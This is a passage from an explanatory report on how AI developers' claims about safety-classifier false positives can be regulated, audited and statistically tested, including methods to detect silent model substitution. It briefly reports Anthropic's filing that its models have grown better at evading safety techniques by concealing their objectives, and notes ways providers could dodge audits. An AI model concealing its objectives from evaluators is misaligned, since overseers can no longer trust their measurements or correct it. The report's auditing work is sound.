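| Published | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Summary of training data; summaries of safety documents where needed to reduce risk |
| Given to officials | Serious incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | Technical documentation; full safety framework and model reports; serious incidents |
| Kept current | Framework reviewed yearly; major changes published with reasons within 30 days | Documentation updated as the model changes; reports on the most capable models usually updated every six months |
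| Truthfulness | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it | No incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to official requests |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The fines differ enormously. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. California's maximum fine for one violation equals about eight minutes of revenue at that rate, while three percent of the quarter's revenue would be $510 million.

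Neither law requires a developer to release a model or loosen a safeguard when it said it would. SB 53's truthfulness rule could apply to a false claim that a classifier stops nearly all requests for help with biological weapons, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The rule would be harder to apply to a false claim about how rarely the classifier blocks students, because that claim concerns inconvenience more than catastrophic risk.

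California's SB 53 makes some voluntary promises enforceable by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The risk assessments missing from OpenAI's Astra releases may therefore be a legal problem as well as a broken promise. If a company's framework promised monthly reports of its false-positive rate, the state's attorney general could probably enforce that too. A company can still weaken its framework, but it must publish its reasons.

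The EU gets more detailed information than California does, but much of it goes only to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission has been able to impose fines under the EU's rules since August 2026. It could therefore penalise a company for misleading officials about a safeguard without customers seeing the report.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic has been a listed company since 19 November 2026, so investors can now sue over its public statements as well as its formal filings. US law treats statements about the future more leniently than statements of fact. A 1995 law generally protects listed companies from private lawsuits over a prediction if they label it as a prediction and add meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without warnings, investors must prove that the company knew the prediction was false.

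This protection doesn't cover initial public offerings, so it doesn't apply to the prediction in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which offered the company's shares. Courts may still dismiss a lawsuit over a prediction that came with specific warnings. The company can be liable for a false statement of fact in the registration statement even if it made an honest mistake. Investors who sue over a statement in a later launch post have to prove that the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the falsehood cost them money.

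"As quickly as we can" would therefore be a weak basis for an investor's lawsuit, because it is vague and about the future. "Fewer than 5% of sessions" is not protected as a prediction, but investors would still have to show that the figure mattered to the value of the shares. It might matter if frequent refusals were driving large customers away. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) links Anthropic's loosening of safeguards in September to customers' complaints about refusals.

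Anthropic said in its registration statement that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company warned that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline as a result". The safety results that developers publish in system cards at release depend on such measurements.

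Anthropic also told investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases, buy from someone else or demand extra protections in their contracts. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The company said the FTC inquiry could lead to significant costs and require it to change the design of its models. Such changes could make safeguards stricter after Anthropic had promised to loosen them.

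Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the filing also discusses problems with Fable's data retention rule, which Anthropic later relaxed for some businesses. He counts these problems among the reasons for slower third-quarter growth, along with unpopular Opus models and competition from Astra. The revenue figures can't show how much each contributed.

Warnings of this kind are weak evidence of how likely a risk is, because a company has good reason to list every risk it can think of. A warning can protect it in court later. Anthropic used about 94 of roughly 300 pages to list risks. Statements about past events are more reliable, and courts have allowed investors to sue companies that described something that had already happened as only a possibility. Anthropic could not safely have warned that the government might one day restrict its models without mentioning the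 export-control order of June 2026.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company says little about the risks to people other than investors. This is mostly because such filings are meant to inform investors. Even if blocked biology questions matter a lot to biologists, Anthropic has to report them only if they matter to investors, for example because they noticeably reduce sales.

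One advantage of filings is that the US securities regulator keeps every version, while companies can rewrite launch posts and system cards without keeping the original. Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 2 November with new text on AI safety, so anyone can compare the two and see what the company added. Its first annual report as a listed company is due by the end of March 2027.

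## How users and researchers can track a release claim

Developers can overwrite their launch posts, system cards and support pages, so anyone who wants to check a promise later should save these documents on the day they appear. A public web archive is preferable because other people can trust the date it records. Some pages don't include a usable date. For example, OpenAI's help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* said it was last updated "19 hours ago", which helps a reader date the update only if they know when the copy was saved.

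Anthropic tightened a rule between two versions of one support page. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* listed attempts to extract the model's reasoning among the requests that could fall back to an Opus model. In the later version, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which also covers Fable 5.2, the company blocks those attempts with no fallback. A customer who saw only the later version wouldn't know about the change. Both versions date the biology update to 6 August on Anthropic's own products, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft platforms "to follow". Someone who tested Fable 5 through Amazon that week may therefore have tested the old classifier.

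### The claim record

The next step is to record each promise along with the result that would count as failure. The table shows these records for the August biology update and for a promise on Anthropic's current support page.

| Field | Biology update, 7 August 2026 | Current promise about Fable models |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words | "reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%" | "fewer false positives than there are today" |
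| Quantity | About 85% | None |
| Unit | Fallbacks; the main text doesn't specify requests or sessions | False positives, as Anthropic defines them |
| Baseline | The classifier before the update | The day the tester saved the page |
| Deadline | Already in effect on Anthropic's own products | None, so the tester chooses six months |
| Test | 200 everyday health and coursework questions, before and after | 200 harmless security tasks, now and in six months |
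| Failure | Blocks fall by less than half | No statistically significant fall |

The tester's questions will differ from Anthropic's traffic, so demanding exactly 85% would be unfair. But Anthropic also said users should see far fewer fallbacks on everyday health questions, and a drop of less than half would be hard to reconcile with that. For the current promise, the tester has to invent the deadline and the threshold, so a failed test would show that Anthropic had made no measurable progress on those tasks in six months, but not that it had broken its promise.

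The biology test also needs results from before the update. A tester who began on 8 August had no baseline, except perhaps on outside platforms that did not yet have the new classifier. Testers should therefore take a first measurement when a developer makes a promise, before anyone knows whether it will matter.

The exact words of a claim matter because small differences can change its meaning. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for software developers, lists the categories in which the company measures "low volumes of false positives". The company's support page lists the same categories as those with its lowest false-positive rates. If users send only 100 harmless requests a day in some category and the classifier blocks 30 of them, the volume of false positives is low but the rate is 30%.

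Sometimes a person tracking a release claim can record little about whether it held. In *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI said it expected "a very small portion of traffic" to GPT-5.3-Codex to be affected by its cybersecurity safeguards, including rerouting to the less capable GPT-5.2. No measurement could show this to be wrong without an agreed meaning of "very small".

The tester should publish the record before running the test, because it is easy to find a change somewhere afterward. Someone who compares 20 subjects, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one "significant" change even if the developer has changed nothing.

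### Prompts and labels

The best prompts come from real work, such as a hospital's past questions or a programming team's past tasks, with private details removed. Prompts written to provoke a refusal can show that false positives exist, but they are little help in estimating how often a normal user encounters one.

At least two people should label each prompt as harmless or not without seeing how the model responded, because someone who knows that the model refused a request is likely to look for a reason. The labellers also need written rules, and in cybersecurity they can use the developer's. Anthropic has published detailed lists of what Fable 5's classifiers should block and allow. Analysing how malware works is on the benign list, along with log analysis and incident response, but debugging malware is on the prohibited list. If a classifier blocks something on the benign list, Anthropic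 itself would probably count it as a false positive.

Some harmless requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, are on neither of those lists. Anthropic classes such scanning as low-risk dual use and may block it as part of its safety margin. Testers should report these requests separately from the benign ones. Otherwise, a developer could dispute the entire result by arguing that it meant to block many of the prompts. Testers should also keep their labels fixed if the developer later changes its lists, so that a change in definitions isn't mistaken for an improvement in the classifier.

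### Running the test

Testers should start a new conversation for each prompt, with memory and web search off. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a changed web page could cause a block even when the prompt alone would not. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation also stays on the Opus model after a fallback unless the user switches back.

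For every run, the tester should save the full response and log at least the following:

| Entry | Use |
|---|---|
| Date, time and request ID | Matching results to updates, and reporting errors to the developer |
| Product and platform | Some platforms get updates later |
| Model requested and model that answered | Identifying fallbacks |
| Stop reason and refusal category | Working out which safeguard blocked the request |
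| Settings, instructions and files | Repeating the run exactly |

Anthropic's API returns most of this information. When the company made its hidden safeguard visible in June, it promised that flagged API requests would return a reason (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). The API now names a category such as "cyber" or "bio", though the field can be empty. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, classifier blocks and the model's own refusals have the same stop reason, and the category identifies the classifier. An empty field may therefore mean the model itself declined.

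Fallbacks can distort repeated runs. After a conversation falls back, Anthropic's system sends later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. It identifies a conversation by its content, so an identical prompt could be sent there too without the classifier checking it again. Five quick repeats might then look like five blocks when there was only one. The simplest solution is to switch fallbacks off when counting blocks and on only when measuring how well the whole service completes tasks. With fallbacks on, the API still returns a refusal if the fallback model is overloaded, so heavy traffic can look like a stricter safeguard.

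Anyone tracking a release claim needs separate scores for tasks the requested model answered, tasks a fallback model answered and tasks that ended in a refusal. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for its testing tool Inspect, that a refusal typically scores zero, exactly like a real failure. Inspect can stop with an error when a model refuses, and it records which model produced each answer. Suppose Fable 5 answers 80 of 100 tasks and solves 60, Opus 4.8 answers 15 and solves six, and five end in refusals. The service as a whole scores 66%, but Fable 5 solved 75% of the tasks it answered. If the overall score later falls and Fable 5's own score does not, the safeguards are a more likely cause than the model. Separate scores would have made the BridgeBench result much easier to interpret.

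Testing OpenAI's safeguards requires more caution because, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily cut off a customer whose traffic looks suspicious too often. If the customer hasn't given each user a separate identifier, the whole organisation can lose access. OpenAI may also block individual requests from customers whose data it doesn't retain, so two organisations could send the same prompts and get different results. Testers should record whether OpenAI retains their data and use a separate identifier for the test.

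Testing the same model version each time also helps, but this isn't always possible. OpenAI offers "snapshots" that are meant to keep a model's behaviour consistent, but the only one listed on its model page for GPT-6 Astra has the model's general name and no date. Testers can at least run the same prompts on a second model from another company. If both models' results shift on the same day, the fault may well be in the test.

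### How many sessions a test needs

Suppose a developer says its safeguards now affect 2% of sessions, down from 5%. To check this, a tester could take a random sample of sessions from before the change and another from after it. By the usual standards, the test should have at most a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the stated size. This second figure is the test's power. The number of sessions needed at each date is approximately:

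n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.05 − 0.02)² ≈ 585

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% standards. The second bracket measures how much the two results vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference the tester hopes to detect. With 585 sessions at each date, the tester would expect about 29 affected sessions before the change and 12 after it. Someone with 50 sessions a week would need almost 12 weeks to collect each sample.

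| Fall in the share affected | Sessions needed at each date |
|---|---|
| 5% to 4% | About 6,740 |
| 5% to 2% | About 585 |
| 40% to 16% | About 51 |

The last two rows both show a 60% reduction, but the test needs far fewer sessions when blocks are common. A group of biologists can therefore detect an improvement in their own field much more easily than a general user can detect one across all subjects, but their result applies only to work like theirs. The formula also assumes that sessions are independent, so 585 sessions from three people provide much less evidence than 585 from different people.

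Sending the same prompts at both dates is more efficient, because differences between prompts no longer obscure the change. But the results then come in pairs, and the formula above no longer applies. Suppose a tester sends 200 harmless prompts in June and again in December:

| | Blocked in December | Answered in December |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked in June | 15 | 15 |
| Answered in June | 3 | 167 |

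Blocks fell from 30 to 18. A test that treats these as two separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.065, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 6.5% of the time. The tester would therefore find no significant change at the usual 5% level.

McNemar's test, a paired test, uses only the 18 prompts whose result changed. If the safeguards were the same, each of these would be equally likely to change in either direction. A split of 15 to 3 or more extreme, in either direction, would then have a probability of about 0.0075, so the observed split is strong evidence of an improvement.

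Repeated runs are still useful, because the same prompt can get different results on the same day. A tester might run each prompt five times, spread over several days, and count it as blocked if at least three runs end in a block. This makes each prompt's result more reliable, but 200 prompts run five times each should still count as 200 observations in the paired test, not 1,000.

### Detecting an unannounced change of model

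A rise in blocked prompts doesn't show whether the developer has also changed the model. Asking the model to identify itself doesn't help much. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models could often name their family and developer, but gave correct technical details, such as their size, less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction could also make a model give a false name.

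A statistical comparison of answers works better. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only the text of the answers:

1. The tester chooses about 25 prompts and collects around ten answers to each from a trusted reference and from the service under test. The model must choose its words with some randomness, so that the answers vary.
2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which they have the same token.
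3. The tester averages these counts for pairs within the reference, pairs within the service and pairs across the two, and calculates a distance: reference average + service average − 2 × cross average.
4. The tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the distance. If few of the shuffled distances are as large as the real one, the two groups probably came from different models or settings.

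For example, suppose two reference answers match at 30 of 50 positions on average, and two answers from the service also match at 30. If a reference answer and a service answer match at 30 as well, the distance is 30 + 30 − 60 = 0. If they match at only 22, the distance is 30 + 30 − 44 = 16. Shuffling then shows whether chance could easily produce a distance of 16.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on models they had altered, for example by compressing the weights to make them cheaper to run. With ten answers per prompt, it detected the altered model 77.4% of the time in the median case. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the providers tested, and all of its services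 passed. The code is public, so others can repeat the comparison.

Outsiders don't have the weights of a closed model such as Fable 5, but they can compare its new answers with its earlier ones. For example, a tester could have saved Fable 5's answers to a few hundred ordinary prompts in June and run the same prompts again in July. If the answers had stayed the same while blocks on debugging tasks rose, the stricter classifier would have been the likely cause.

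The test can't identify what changed, and a difference doesn't mean the answers are worse. On a set of programming tasks, the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy scores. Cai and colleagues also found that a provider could escape detection by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. When it did so for 20% of requests, the test did no better than chance.

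A provider could also recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that specially constructed queries make this easier. Ordinary-looking prompts are harder to recognise, and a tester should keep some of them unpublished.

Researchers have since made monitoring much cheaper. Before a model produces a token, it calculates a probability for every possible one, and some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour and watched for shifts in these values. They estimated that this would cost $0.14 a year for one model at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. Over more than four months they monitored 189 services and found 37 suspected changes, 34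 of them in open-weight models. They asked four providers about some of these changes, but two didn't reply and the other two said they couldn't share details.

The main limitation is that only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned these probabilities. Anthropic did not offer them in March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a method, B3IT, that needs only the first word of each answer. It uses prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely. With randomness set to its minimum, a model normally gives the same first word every time, but on these prompts it gives sometimes one and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the model usually makes one word more likely, so the other stops appearing.

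To find such prompts, the researchers sent short random inputs three times each and kept those that produced different words. They then monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. The method failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers couldn't see the first word. It also requires control over the randomness setting, which some developers don't allow.

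Customers who buy access to a model through a reseller can compare the reseller's service with the developer's own. *KBF* (2026) describes a test of this kind that caught all 155 substitutions the researchers tried, with no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. The test can expose a reseller that supplies a cheaper model, but it can't detect changes the developer makes to its own service, because that service is the reference.

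None of these methods can prove that a determined provider is honest. Cai and colleagues think the strongest option is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that can certify which software and weights are running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced total output by less than 3%. But the provider has to install it and let customers check the certificates. Certifying only the weights would not have settled the argument over Fable 5 in July, because Anthropic had changed the classifier in front of the model.

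### What outsiders cannot measure

Even a well-run outside test can't establish a developer's overall rates, because only the developer has all its customers' traffic. If a hospital finds that Fable blocks 12% of its questions, a claim of less than 5% across all sessions could still be true, though the hospital's figure may be more useful to other hospitals.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whether looser safeguards let more harm through. They would need dangerous requests, experts to judge the answers, and permission from the developer, without which they could lose their accounts. Small tests reveal little about rare failures. If a classifier catches all 300 harmful requests in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1%. People who want to misuse a model will also send different requests from those on a tester's list.

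Vetted government testers can do some checks that the public can't. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) employ specialists who can handle dangerous material, and developers can give them access that the public doesn't get. With enough access, they could run the same harmful and harmless requests on the old and new classifiers. They could also test the model with its safeguards off to see how much it would help an attacker if the classifier missed a harmful request.

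Anthropic reported that CAISI found both the June and July safeguards extraordinarily strong, but customers can't tell from that whether one was stronger than the other. A published comparison of miss rates would show the difference. Institutes like CAISI also depend on developers for access and may have to keep results confidential, so their involvement alone isn't enough to let outsiders check a claim.

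### Disclosures that would help

Developers could close much of the gap by publishing three kinds of information. They could report blocks in the same units each time, ideally as a share of both requests and sessions. They could keep a dated log of changes to each classifier, including when each platform received them. With every update, they could publish both error rates for the old and new versions, measured on the same test set.

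An entry could be as short as this invented example: "On 7 August, biology classifier 2 replaced classifier 1 in our apps. Biology fallbacks fell from 3% to 0.45% of sessions. On a fixed set of 1,000 harmful requests, misses rose from eight to nine." Readers could see that the 85% reduction in fallbacks had hardly affected safety on that test. If misses had risen from eight to 80, the same reduction would look much worse.

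Developers have reasons to withhold some of this information. The first is that attackers would read it too. They could learn from a log when a new and less tested classifier had arrived, and from miss rates for each topic where to concentrate. When Anthropic apologised for its hidden safeguard in June, it said that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", and that building robust ones takes time. It also charges for some blocked requests, partly to discourage large-scale attempts to bypass the safeguards.

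The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold test prompts and detailed weaknesses, but a weak reason to withhold overall miss rates. Attackers can already learn from the API whether a classifier blocked them, and usually which one. A single miss rate for all of biology would give them little more useful information. Developers could share results for narrower topics with government testers and publish the overall figures after a short delay.

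The other objection is customers' privacy. To find out whether a block was a mistake, someone usually has to examine the request, which may contain medical records or unpublished research. Some businesses don't let the developer keep their data. Even a bare count can reveal something if only one or two laboratories use a service for a particular kind of work.

Privacy limits how precisely a developer can measure false positives in real traffic, but it doesn't prevent the other disclosures. The system can count fallbacks without anyone reading the requests, and developers can leave out figures for very small groups. They can measure both error rates on requests that experts wrote for testing or that customers agreed to share. A dated log of classifier changes contains no customer data.
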